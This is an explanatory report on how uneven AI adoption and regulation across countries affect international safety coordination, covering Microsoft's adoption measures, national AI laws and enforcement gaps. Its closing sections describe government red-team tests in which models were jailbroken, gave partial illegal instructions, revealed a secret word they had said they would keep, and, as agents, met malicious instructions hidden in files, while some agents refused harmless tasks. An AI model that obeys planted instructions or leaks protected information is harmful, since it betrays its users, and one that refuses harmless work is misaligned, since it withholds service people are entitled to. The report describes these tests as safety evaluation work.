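# How uneven AI adoption and regulation affect international safety coordination

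## What do AI adoption, light regulation and safety coordination mean?

Safety coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is joint action by states to address its risks. States may agree on technical standards, test systems together, report accidents to one another or accept binding limits. AI use and regulation vary widely among them. Fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide use AI products, but in a few countries most do. Some governments have passed laws written for AI, while others rely on voluntary guidance and existing laws. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether these differences endanger everyone or give governments a useful range of experiments to learn from.

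### Adoption, rules and enforcement

AI adoption, which some sources call diffusion, is the share of a population, or of organisations, that uses AI products. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of that year. Such a count gives equal weight to a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a nurse who asks one about a dose, so it shows how many people use AI products but shows much less about what depends on the answers.

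Rules on paper are the laws, regulations and guidance that a state has issued. Light regulation means relying on voluntary guidance and existing law, with few binding duties specific to AI. AI products are still subject to a good deal of existing legislation. In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, treats even a decision not to legislate as a form of regulation, because it leaves the matter to the market, social norms and the people who design the systems. Countries are also difficult to compare because their rules keep changing. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a common taxonomy of AI regulation partly because governments have been passing new laws while revoking recent orders.

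Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers a state has to make its rules effective. People can easily confuse it with the rules themselves. Comparing two hypothetical countries may help to distinguish adoption, rules and enforcement.

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Arden and Belmar, start out alike. In each, 30% of adults use AI products, the law requires an independent safety audit before a medical chatbot goes on sale, and 100 inspectors check that the audits took place. If adoption in Arden rises to 60% while its law and inspectorate stay the same, many more people there may get a wrong dose from a chatbot. If Belmar instead replaces its audit requirement with a voluntary code, its rules become lighter, but its people use AI as much as before, and its inspectors can still pursue sellers under ordinary medical and consumer law. If Belmar instead keeps its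 audit requirement but cuts its inspectors to five, the two countries still have the same law, but a company selling an unaudited chatbot is much less likely to be caught in Belmar.

The European Union (EU) is an example of one law with unequal enforcement. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to risk and applies in all 27 member states, but leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities. By April 2026 only a few countries had designated those authorities, and only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in place, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). Lack of money is part of the reason. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and that technology companies were hiring away the experts regulators need, according to Bloomberg Law's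 *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025). Poland planned a new enforcement authority, but after budget pressure, a draft of February 2026 put the unit that would do the daily enforcement work inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*.

The gap between AI rules on paper and the capacity to carry them out extends beyond Europe. The Global Index on Responsible AI, a comparison of 135 countries by a South African research centre, found in 2026 that laws, strategies and international commitments were spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools behind them, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international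 organisation based in Beijing, graded 24 countries on 22 indicators. About two-thirds had what the assessors call relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth had them for controls on deployment, such as limits on what a system has permission to do.

These grades are based on public information, so they would be too low for a state that tests AI systems without publicising it and might be too high for one that announces programmes it has not staffed. Of the 24 countries graded, 13 are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income. High-income countries had stronger grades overall, but three is too small a number to conclude much about poorer countries.

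### Developing models and deploying them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build these models. Deployment means using a model in a product, an office or a public service, and it happens almost everywhere. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) uses separate indices for frontier development, infrastructure and use, and a country's rank can differ between them. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet it ranked 21st in the world by adoption in early 2026, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first.

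Only the government of a country that hosts AI developers can inspect their laboratories, require tests before a model is released or restrict its training. These decisions affect the model's users in every country. The government's power to make them hardly depends on how many of its own citizens use AI.

A country with many users and no developers cannot do any of that, but it can decide whether a hospital, a bank or a police force may use the finished product, and it can set conditions for sale. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that some readers of the AI Act see its territorial provisions as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the law by moving themselves or their systems abroad. Failures also come to light in countries with many users, and if nobody there records them, the developer's home government may never hear of them.

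Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken the connection between the two roles. Once a developer has published the parameters, its home government can no longer recall the model, and users in other countries can alter it and pass it on. Development rules therefore matter mostly before release, and safety after release depends on the capacity of the countries where the model is used.

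The distinction affects who has to take part in an agreement. A limit on training the most dangerous models would need to be signed by the few states that host developers, and their adoption rates would hardly matter. A system for detecting harms from AI in use would need many more states to take part, including some with very few inspectors.

### Four levels of coordination

Forms of safety coordination can usefully be ranked by how much they require of the states that join.

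Shared technical standards are the least demanding level of coordination. States, often working through industry experts, agree on terms, test methods and documentation, and each state decides whether to make them compulsory. For example, two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set up a subcommittee on AI, and Smuha describes China and the United States competing to lead it. A state with few officials can adopt a standard that others have written, so almost any state can take part at this level.

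Joint testing requires skilled staff, access to models and some willingness to show foreign colleagues how one's own evaluations work. In July 2025, for example, members of an international network of government AI testing bodies ran a joint exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Few states have the specialists to contribute. The standards and procedures for such assessments also remain confined to a small number of countries, and one proposal in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) responds to this.

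Incident reporting requires a state to collect accounts of failures, usually from companies that would rather keep them private, and to tell other governments what they need to know. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, published a common reporting framework in 2025 that proposes compatible items of information and lets countries adapt them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains that reporting depends on an agreed definition of an "AI incident". Reports also need to be written with care, since details can reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, and each country needs somebody to receive them. Fewer than 30% of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises, although more than half took part in some kind of international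 mechanism.

Binding limits with verification are the most demanding level of coordination, because a state gives up some freedom of action and then lets outsiders check that it has done so. The model is nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. AI has no equivalent. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 are not binding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes institutions modeled on the nuclear ones and suggests that joint work by national testing institutes, a less demanding level of coordination, could help states prepare for them.

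### The worry and its rival

Three terms from economics and law often come up in arguments about uneven rules. Leapfrogging means adopting a new technology without first using the older one or building the supporting institutions, as when people get mobile phones in places that never had landlines. Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity in one jurisdiction to avoid the rules of another. In a race to the bottom, countries loosen their rules in turn because each fears losing business to the others.

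Fast AI adoption under light rules may weaken safety everywhere, including in strictly governed countries. When a country adopts AI quickly, perhaps by leapfrogging, and asks little of the companies that supply it, those companies could gain a large market in which safety work earns them nothing. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. Governments elsewhere could then feel pressure to relax their own rules, making shared standards harder to agree on. Marwala's article names no developer that has moved to avoid safety rules, so it is better read as an explanation of how this could happen than as evidence that it does.

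*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes much of the push against AI safeguards to the belief that rivals are racing ahead without any, and calls the picture of Chinese AI development as a "wild west" largely a myth. If that is right, governments could weaken their safeguards to keep up with a competitor that has safeguards of its own.

Smuha argues that the danger is most real where a government has no reason to control AI. Normally it has one, because uncontrolled AI hurts its own citizens. It has none when the product is purely for export and the harm falls abroad, as with tools for meddling in foreign elections, or when it does not regard the result as a harm, for instance because it cares less about privacy than its neighbours do.

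The rival view holds that different rules let countries learn from one another. It goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that towns with different policies compete for residents, which later writers extended to regulation. Smuha is somewhat sympathetic to this view and gives two arguments for applying it to AI. First, nobody yet knows which rules work, and a mistake in a worldwide standard would apply everywhere, leaving no other model in use to show that something better was possible. Second, AI will affect countries differently, and rules designed for rich economies may suit poor ones badly. She adds that a standard acceptable to every government may offer only the lowest level of protection that any of them will tolerate. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* applies a related theory, experimentalist governance, to the EU. Under this theory, jurisdictions pursue broad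 common aims by their own methods, compare the results and revise.

The two views are less opposed than they first appear. Smuha ends by recommending common rules where harm crosses borders and letting rules vary elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly holds that coordination does not require identical regulation, provided that states attend to the gaps between their systems. The remaining dispute is over how much of the harm from AI crosses borders and how readily companies move. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments and companies must trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, where incompatible national rules split the market.

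A country can learn from its neighbour's lighter rules only if someone in the neighbouring country records what went wrong and shares it. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

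## Do the countries that adopt AI fastest have the lightest rules?

Microsoft's adoption ranking does not clearly show that light rules speed up AI adoption. The top two countries, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore, have no general AI law, but the EU's AI Act applies in Ireland and France, which rank third and fourth. Japan and India have light rules but much lower adoption. How to interpret the ranking depends on how Microsoft calculates its figures and which AI rules companies actually have to follow.

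### Adoption in the second quarter of 2026

From April to June 2026, 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI, one percentage point more than in the previous quarter, according to Microsoft figures reported in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The UAE had the highest rate at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway were each just under 50%, South Korea was at 40.6% and the United States was at 33.0%. Japan was at only 24.7%, but its rate grew more, relative to its earlier level, than any other country's, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

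Adoption was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The Global North here means rich industrial countries, including Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, according to a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Microsoft describes the gap between the two groups as widening, and it has grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 now. But adoption in the North was 1.75 times that in the South in early 2025 and is 1.78 times now, so adoption is growing at about the same proportional rate in both groups.

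### From computer logs to a national rate

Microsoft estimates these rates from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues developed the method at Microsoft and describe it in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). They take users who have agreed to share diagnostic data and are active for at least 90 minutes a month, then look for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek.

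The share of Windows users who visit these services would overstate adoption in a country where few people own a computer, so Misra and colleagues multiply it by a device factor. This factor is the estimated number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, rescaled to run from 0.1 in the lowest-ranked country to 1 in the top tenth of countries. To add AI use on phones, they assume that it splits between phones and computers in the same proportion as web traffic in general.

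Suppose that 40% of the sampled Windows users in a country use AI and that its device factor is 0.5. Then 20% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If the country's phone traffic is 1.5 times its computer traffic, the estimate for phone use is 20% × 1.5, or 30%. Some people do both. Misra and colleagues treat the two habits as independent, so the overlap is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, and the national rate is 20 + 30 − 6 = 44%. But they acknowledge that people who use AI on a computer are more likely than others to use it on a phone too, so the true overlap is probably larger and the method slightly overstates adoption.

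Another adjustment matters more for comparing Europe with the rest of the world. In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data, so the sample is small and possibly unrepresentative. When a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's own data with the global average, which gets more weight as the opt-in rate falls. Suppose half of users worldwide share data but only a tenth do in one European country. That country's own data then get a weight of one-fifth. If 60% of its sampled users used AI and the global figure were 20%, Microsoft would use 28% in the rest of the calculation.

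This pulls the estimates for countries with little data towards the world average. If people there use AI more than that, as seems likely in rich parts of Europe, the published rate will be too low. This probably makes adoption under the EU's AI Act look lower than it is.

The method has other gaps. Microsoft has limited telemetry from Russia, Iran and, in part, China, and the 2025 list of 19 services omits Doubao, ByteDance's popular Chinese chatbot. Misra and colleagues report that China's rate rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, but their country table has China at 15.4%, probably because it pools data going back to late 2024. Countries with small populations or little traffic get a regional average. Ghana, Nigeria and Mali all have 10.1% in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), so the figures don't show how the three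 differ.

The measure also leaves out people who encounter AI without using a chatbot, such as job applicants whose applications go through an automated filter and patients whose scans are read by hospital software. Many AI laws target these uses.

The World Bank provides an independent check. Its researchers used another company's traffic data to rank economies by ChatGPT visits per internet user. Misra and colleagues compared this measure with Microsoft's and found that Singapore, the United States and Canada rank high on both. The two measures agree less well for small economies. Suriname is near the top of the World Bank's ranking, but Microsoft's figure for it was 8.3% in early 2025. The Microsoft team suspects that a few heavy users distort the traffic data for tiny countries. This is plausible, but Microsoft's figure for Suriname is an average for a group of neighbouring countries,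 so it can't confirm the explanation.

India's measured AI adoption depends heavily on who is counted. Microsoft estimated that 17.6% of working-age Indians used AI in the first quarter of 2026, just below the world average. In a survey by ADP, a payroll company, 80% of Indian employees used AI several times a week, the highest share of any country, according to Prokerala's *4 in 5 Indian employees use AI weekly, highest in the world* (2026). Both figures could be right, because ADP surveyed employees, and many working-age Indians are farmers, self-employed, casual workers or outside the labour force.

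Microsoft's figures are good enough to distinguish countries where most adults use AI from those where a third or a tenth do, but differences of two or three percentage points are too small to support conclusions, and the figures for China are weak altogether.

### Which duties bind, and who enforces them

The UAE has published principles for developing and using AI, including a national charter in 2024, but they carry no penalties. Its binding AI rules cover only particular places and products. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial law, a data protection commissioner enforces a 2023 regulation on companies that process personal data with autonomous systems. Dubai's transport authority licenses self-driving vehicles under a 2023 law. General criminal law also applies to AI users, and the UAE's law on online rumours is strict.

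Singapore has taken a similar approach but offers more guidance. Its government issued a voluntary governance framework in 2019, later added versions for generative AI and AI agents, and offers companies a free testing toolkit called AI Verify. One of its few binding rules specific to AI is a 2024 law against publishing digitally altered images or recordings of candidates during elections. Companies that use AI in Singapore still answer to strong regulators, though. The data protection commission can fine a large company up to 10% of its annual turnover in the country, and the health sciences authority must approve AI medical devices.

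Japan passed an AI law in 2025 to promote research and use. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved, but they cannot fine anyone under the act. Japan's data protection authority can still use its own powers in cases involving personal data.

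India's government decided in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 to rely on existing law for now. It has since amended its rules for online platforms, which must now label AI-generated images, audio and video. A platform that ignores the rules may lose its protection from liability for what users post. India also passed a general data protection law in 2023, but its main duties for companies do not apply until 2027.

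South Korea has gone further than any of these four. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI, which covers areas such as health care, hiring and loan decisions. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage risks and arrange for human oversight, and developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

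The EU's AI Act is much broader. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, such as social scoring, and violating these bans carries the Act's largest fines, up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Since that August, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, while national authorities are responsible for most other AI products. Some companies may apply the same rules worldwide to avoid making several versions of a product, which is known as the Brussels Effect.

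The act's longest list of duties concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for systems like these, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadline, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), and most member states had still not designated a regulator.

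In the United States, binding AI rules come mostly from the states. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must still obey these laws unless a court or Congress overrides them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to a state office. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

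China also lacks a single AI law, but it has issued binding rules, first for recommendation algorithms, then for synthetic media, and in 2023 for generative AI. Before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. The 2023 rules do not cover companies and research institutes that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public in China.

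Companies therefore face different duties even among the jurisdictions with binding law. China's rules focus on what public chatbots produce, California's on how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk, and the EU's on particular uses of AI and the models behind them. Ranking these regimes from light to strict would require deciding which of these concerns matters most. China is probably the strictest for a chatbot company, but a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers will have more to do in the EU once the delayed duties apply.

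### Adoption next to binding law

The table ranks eleven economies by AI adoption. The figures for India, Romania, China and Bangladesh are from Microsoft's report on the first quarter of 2026. The others are for the second quarter, as البيان and 凤凰网 reported them.

| Economy | AI adoption | Binding rules written for AI | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 73.3% | No general law; rules in one business zone and for vehicles in Dubai | Zone's data commissioner, Dubai's transport authority |
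| Singapore | 64.3% | No general law; ban on altered election images | Election officials |
| France | 49.6% | EU AI Act, with high-risk duties delayed | EU AI Office, national authorities |
| South Korea | 40.6% | AI Basic Act, with fines on hold | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| United States | 33.0% | State laws, such as California's | Mostly state attorneys general |
| Germany | 32.3% | EU AI Act, with high-risk duties delayed | EU AI Office, national authorities |
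| Japan | 24.7% | Promotion act without fines | No penalties to enforce |
| India | 17.6% (first quarter) | Labelling rules for platforms | Information technology ministry |
| Romania | 17.5% (first quarter) | EU AI Act, with high-risk duties delayed | EU AI Office, national authorities |
| China | 16.4% (first quarter) | Registration, security and labelling rules for public services | Cyberspace Administration |
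| Bangladesh | 7.8% (first quarter) | National policy only | No AI regulator in operation |

Four of these economies clearly have light rules: the UAE, Singapore, Japan and India. Their average adoption is about 45%, compared with 33% for the three EU countries. Without the UAE and Singapore, the light-rule average falls to 21%. The apparent advantage therefore comes entirely from two small, rich and highly connected states, which are also exceptional in ways unrelated to AI law.

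Differences among countries with the same law are just as large. Within the EU, adoption in the first quarter of 2026 ranged from 17.5% in Romania to 48.4% in Ireland. Romania's rate was almost the same as that of India, which has no AI statute. The act applies to both Romania and Ireland, so it cannot explain the 31-point difference between them, although national enforcement may differ.

South Korea and Japan make a useful comparison because they are high-income neighbours where chatbots at first worked much better in English than in the local language. South Korea has the more demanding AI law and much higher adoption. In the quarter its act took effect, its adoption rate rose by 6.4 points, the largest gain of any economy in Microsoft's table, and it had the largest gain again in the following quarter, according to RYT9. A country can therefore introduce binding duties without an immediate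 slump in use, but this example does not show that strict rules are harmless, since South Korean officials were not yet fining anyone.

The same caution applies to France and Ireland, because their figures are from the spring of 2026, before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied. Those duties will fall on companies that supply or use hiring software or credit scoring, while Microsoft's measure counts people who open a chatbot. The Act could therefore slow AI adoption in hospitals and banks considerably without changing Microsoft's figure. A better test would measure how the number of European employers and lenders using high-risk AI changes from before to after December 2027, and compare that with the change in a country that has no such duties.

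Causation could also run in the other direction, because a government whose citizens already use AI heavily has more reason to regulate it. Wealth could explain both, since a rich state can more easily afford the technology and the officials to write a law. In either case, high adoption and strict rules would occur together even if the rules slowed adoption.

### Income, connectivity and language

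Income is the most obvious other explanation for fast adoption. Misra and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' AI adoption and GDP per person, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this correlation comes from how Microsoft measures adoption. It multiplies AI use by a factor that reflects how many people own computers. Because computer ownership is higher in richer countries, they would tend to rank higher even if Windows users everywhere were equally likely to use AI.

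This does not make the finding wrong, since people without a device can hardly use a chatbot, but it makes the figure of 0.83 weaker evidence than it first appears about whether people who could use AI choose to do so. For that question, Misra and colleagues looked only at people with internet access. On this basis, Zambia's rate rises from 12% to 34% and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%. Among economies with enough data for their own estimate, the 15 with the lowest internet access had an average of 23% of people online using AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. They conclude that the main obstacle is lack of access rather than lack of demand.

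That conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation can produce odd results. In the same data, 55% of Burundi's internet users appear to use AI, more than in Norway. Burundi has no estimate of its own, so its figure is an average for East Africa divided by the small share of Burundians who are online. Internet users in poor countries are also likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than people who are offline, so adoption may be lower among the next people to get a connection, a possibility mentioned in the paper.

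According to the first-quarter report, about 89% of people in the Global South have electricity, 66% use the internet and 48% have basic digital skills, but only 15% use AI. In the Global North the figures are 98%, 90%, 70% and 28%. A lack of electricity or internet access is enough to explain why someone does not use a chatbot, whatever their country's AI laws.

Income does not fully explain differences in adoption. In early 2025, Jordan had an income of about $4,500 per person and an adoption rate of 25%, while Japan's income was more than seven times as high and its adoption rate was only 17%. Language seems to be part of the explanation for Japan. Adoption there sped up as models improved. According to Microsoft, accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% for earlier models to over 90% for recent ones. South Korea's adoption rose by about five percentage points in the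 second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. The timing is consistent with language affecting adoption, but other changes in the same months may also have contributed, and Microsoft also credits the start of national AI policies in Japan.

Governments can also encourage adoption directly. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) links the lead of the UAE, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. Three of these six countries are subject to the AI Act. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* also credits "regulatory pragmatism" for the UAE's lead. Light rules may well have helped, but the UAE introduced them in the same years as the other measures, so we cannot tell from its success how much they contributed.

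Misra and colleagues raise regulation as one possible reason why the United States and Denmark have lower adoption than their incomes would predict. Regulation might have held back adoption in Denmark, which is in the EU, but something else must have held it back in the United States, which has almost no federal AI law.

The available evidence is therefore consistent with AI rules having a small effect on consumer adoption, in either direction, or no effect. It gives little support to the idea that a country must loosen its rules to catch up. A government that copied the UAE's light rules but lacked its connectivity, public investment and wealth would have no reason to expect the same adoption rate.

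### Plans without regulators

Bangladesh shows how strictness on paper can mislead. Its 2026 national AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Classifying countries by their policy documents would put Bangladesh among the stricter ones, and its 7.8% adoption rate would then look like evidence that strict rules slow adoption. But Chowdhury and Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, report that only 38% of people in rural areas have internet access and that major government databases cannot exchange data. They expect one of the proposed bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning.

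They describe a similar gap in three other countries. Ghana launched an AI strategy in 2023, but its cabinet approved it only in February 2026, and the Responsible AI Office it promised did not yet exist when they wrote in April. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an ethics council, which did not exist either. Rwanda estimated that its 2023 policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, but it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2%, by the end of 2023.

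The title of their article refers to laws, but most of these texts are policies and strategies. A strategy creates no duty that a company could breach, so a country with a strategy and no office to carry it out has light regulation. A binding statute can matter even without inspectors, because a future government could hire them and enforce the law without passing a new one, and in some countries people can sue a company themselves.

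Chowdhury and Das argue that the obstacle is structural, not a lack of political will. They cite the AGILE Index 2025, a comparison of 40 countries, which puts middle-income countries over 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in their capacity to implement AI regulation. They also think governments have borrowed designs from elsewhere without the institutions that make them work. UNESCO and Germany's development agency advised Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh. Nigerian officials drew on a Google report that recommended putting government services in the cloud. Google, which sells cloud services, committed $2.1 million to developing the country's strategy.

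Publishing a policy first can help a ministry win a budget and show companies what to expect. Rwanda has not opened its AI office, but it has made progress elsewhere, raising internet use from 26% of its population in 2020 to 62% in 2024. Chowdhury and Das do not want poorer countries to wait either. They recommend a single, well-funded regulator, compatible government databases, training for civil servants before AI systems arrive, and a focus on two or three sectors. They object to unenforceable policies because these mislead citizens into thinking they are protected and investors into thinking there is a working regulator.

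Richer governments are short of staff too, though less so. The EU's AI Office has about 140 employees for the whole bloc, but European data protection authorities have enforced the same data protection law since 2018 and can already act against many companies that misuse personal data in AI systems.

A company's expected penalty for breaking a rule is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If regulators catch one violation in a hundred, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $10,000 per violation. If they catch half, a $50,000 fine has an expected cost of $25,000. Singapore, which has few AI laws but experienced regulators, may therefore be a stricter place to sell an unsafe medical AI product than a country with a long AI policy and no staff to enforce it. No dataset yet records how often regulators in different countries detect and punish violations involving AI, so comparisons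 of national rules mostly count policy documents.

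## How do fast adoption and light rules change deployment risks?

Fast adoption gives an AI product more chances to fail, and light rules can make a failure more likely to hurt somebody. But people also make harmful mistakes without AI, so a country that adopts it slowly is not necessarily safer.

### Counting the harm

The harm from an AI product depends on how often people use it, how often it fails, how severe the failures are and what share of them somebody catches in time. Suppose doctors in one country use an AI product in a million consultations a year, and one time in 10,000 it gives advice that would injure the patient if the doctor followed it. That makes 100 dangerous failures a year. If doctors, pharmacists and software checks catch 80% of them, 20 patients are injured, compared with 70 if they catch only 30%.

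If use doubles and nothing else changes, injuries double too, with 20 more in the country with good checks and 70 more in the country with poor ones. Fast growth could also weaken the checks. If the same pharmacists have to review twice as many AI-assisted prescriptions and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, injuries rise from 20 to 80. To keep injuries at 20, they would have to catch 90% of the errors. The count also leaves out severity, which matters because 20 deaths are far worse than 70 rashes.

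These figures leave out the mistakes that doctors make on their own. Suppose that without AI they injure 500 patients in every million consultations, and that the AI product prevents 50 of these injuries. In a country where checks catch 80% of the product's failures, it causes 20 injuries and prevents 50, so each year of delay leads to 30 more injuries. In a country where checks catch 30%, it causes 70 and prevents 50, so adopting it leads to 20 more injuries.

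In poorer countries, mistakes without AI can be very common. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9. They also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. AI could therefore prevent more harm there than in a rich country, but fewer experienced staff are available to notice when it is wrong.

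### What light rules change

Testing before use affects the failure rate. If the law doesn't require it, careful companies may still test, but a careless one can sell a product that fails once in 1,000 consultations while a competitor's fails once in 10,000. Doctors would struggle to tell the two apart, since a doctor who used the worse product 20 times a week would see a dangerous failure only about once a year.

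A duty to report incidents mainly prevents later failures. Suppose a medical chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names about once a year in each of 50 clinics. Each clinic may treat its case as a one-off. An office that received all the reports would get about one a week and could soon see the pattern. It could warn the clinics or halt the service, as some regulators have done with the chatbot Grok.

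Recourse is a way for an injured person to get compensation or have a decision corrected. Like a fine, compensation gives a company a reason to spend money on checks only if the company is likely to have to pay it. In the example above, raising the catch rate from 30% to 80% prevents 50 injuries. If each successful claim costs the company $10,000, better checks save it $250,000 a year when half of the victims claim successfully, but only $10,000 when one in 50 does. Ordinary law on negligence or faulty products may provide enough recourse, but victims have to know that AI was involved and be able to afford a court case.

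Most countries also depend on safeguards that developers built and tested abroad. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI in African settings. None documents access to a model before its release, so their evidence came too late to affect the developer's release decision. In the joint test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools.

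Lack of money does not fully explain this arrangement. Canada is rich, but it also has no documented record of running models in any of the network's three published exercises, and Adan and colleagues could not tell whether either country had chosen its role. Independent testing can also be fairly cheap. A South African team with no outside funding measured how well models recognise sentiment in local languages, using university computers, some rented computing power and volunteer annotators, and kept control of its own methods. Testing a frontier model for dangerous behaviour is harder, because the developer decides who gets access and on what terms.

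### Safeguards outside English

A chatbot's main safeguards are its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters that screen prompts and answers. If these work less well in some languages, a product that passed its tests in English can fail more often in a country that imports it.

In February 2025, government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests, and people who knew each language judged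 whether the answers were acceptable.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Acceptable answers were slightly less common in most other languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English rate. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili). In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan hospital's choice of model could matter more than the average gap between languages. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

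Kenyan annotators found answers that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. In some cases, a model gave part of the illegal instructions before warning that they were illegal. In another case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then did.

The institutes chose many of these prompts to provoke bad answers, so the percentages don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, and we cannot use them directly in the calculation above. Most results also come from a single run with few annotators, and some prompts lost their meaning in translation.

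The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores than in the chatbot test. One model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the other about 23%. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly, so the low scores partly reflect incompetence. English was only marginally ahead overall, and only for the better model. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

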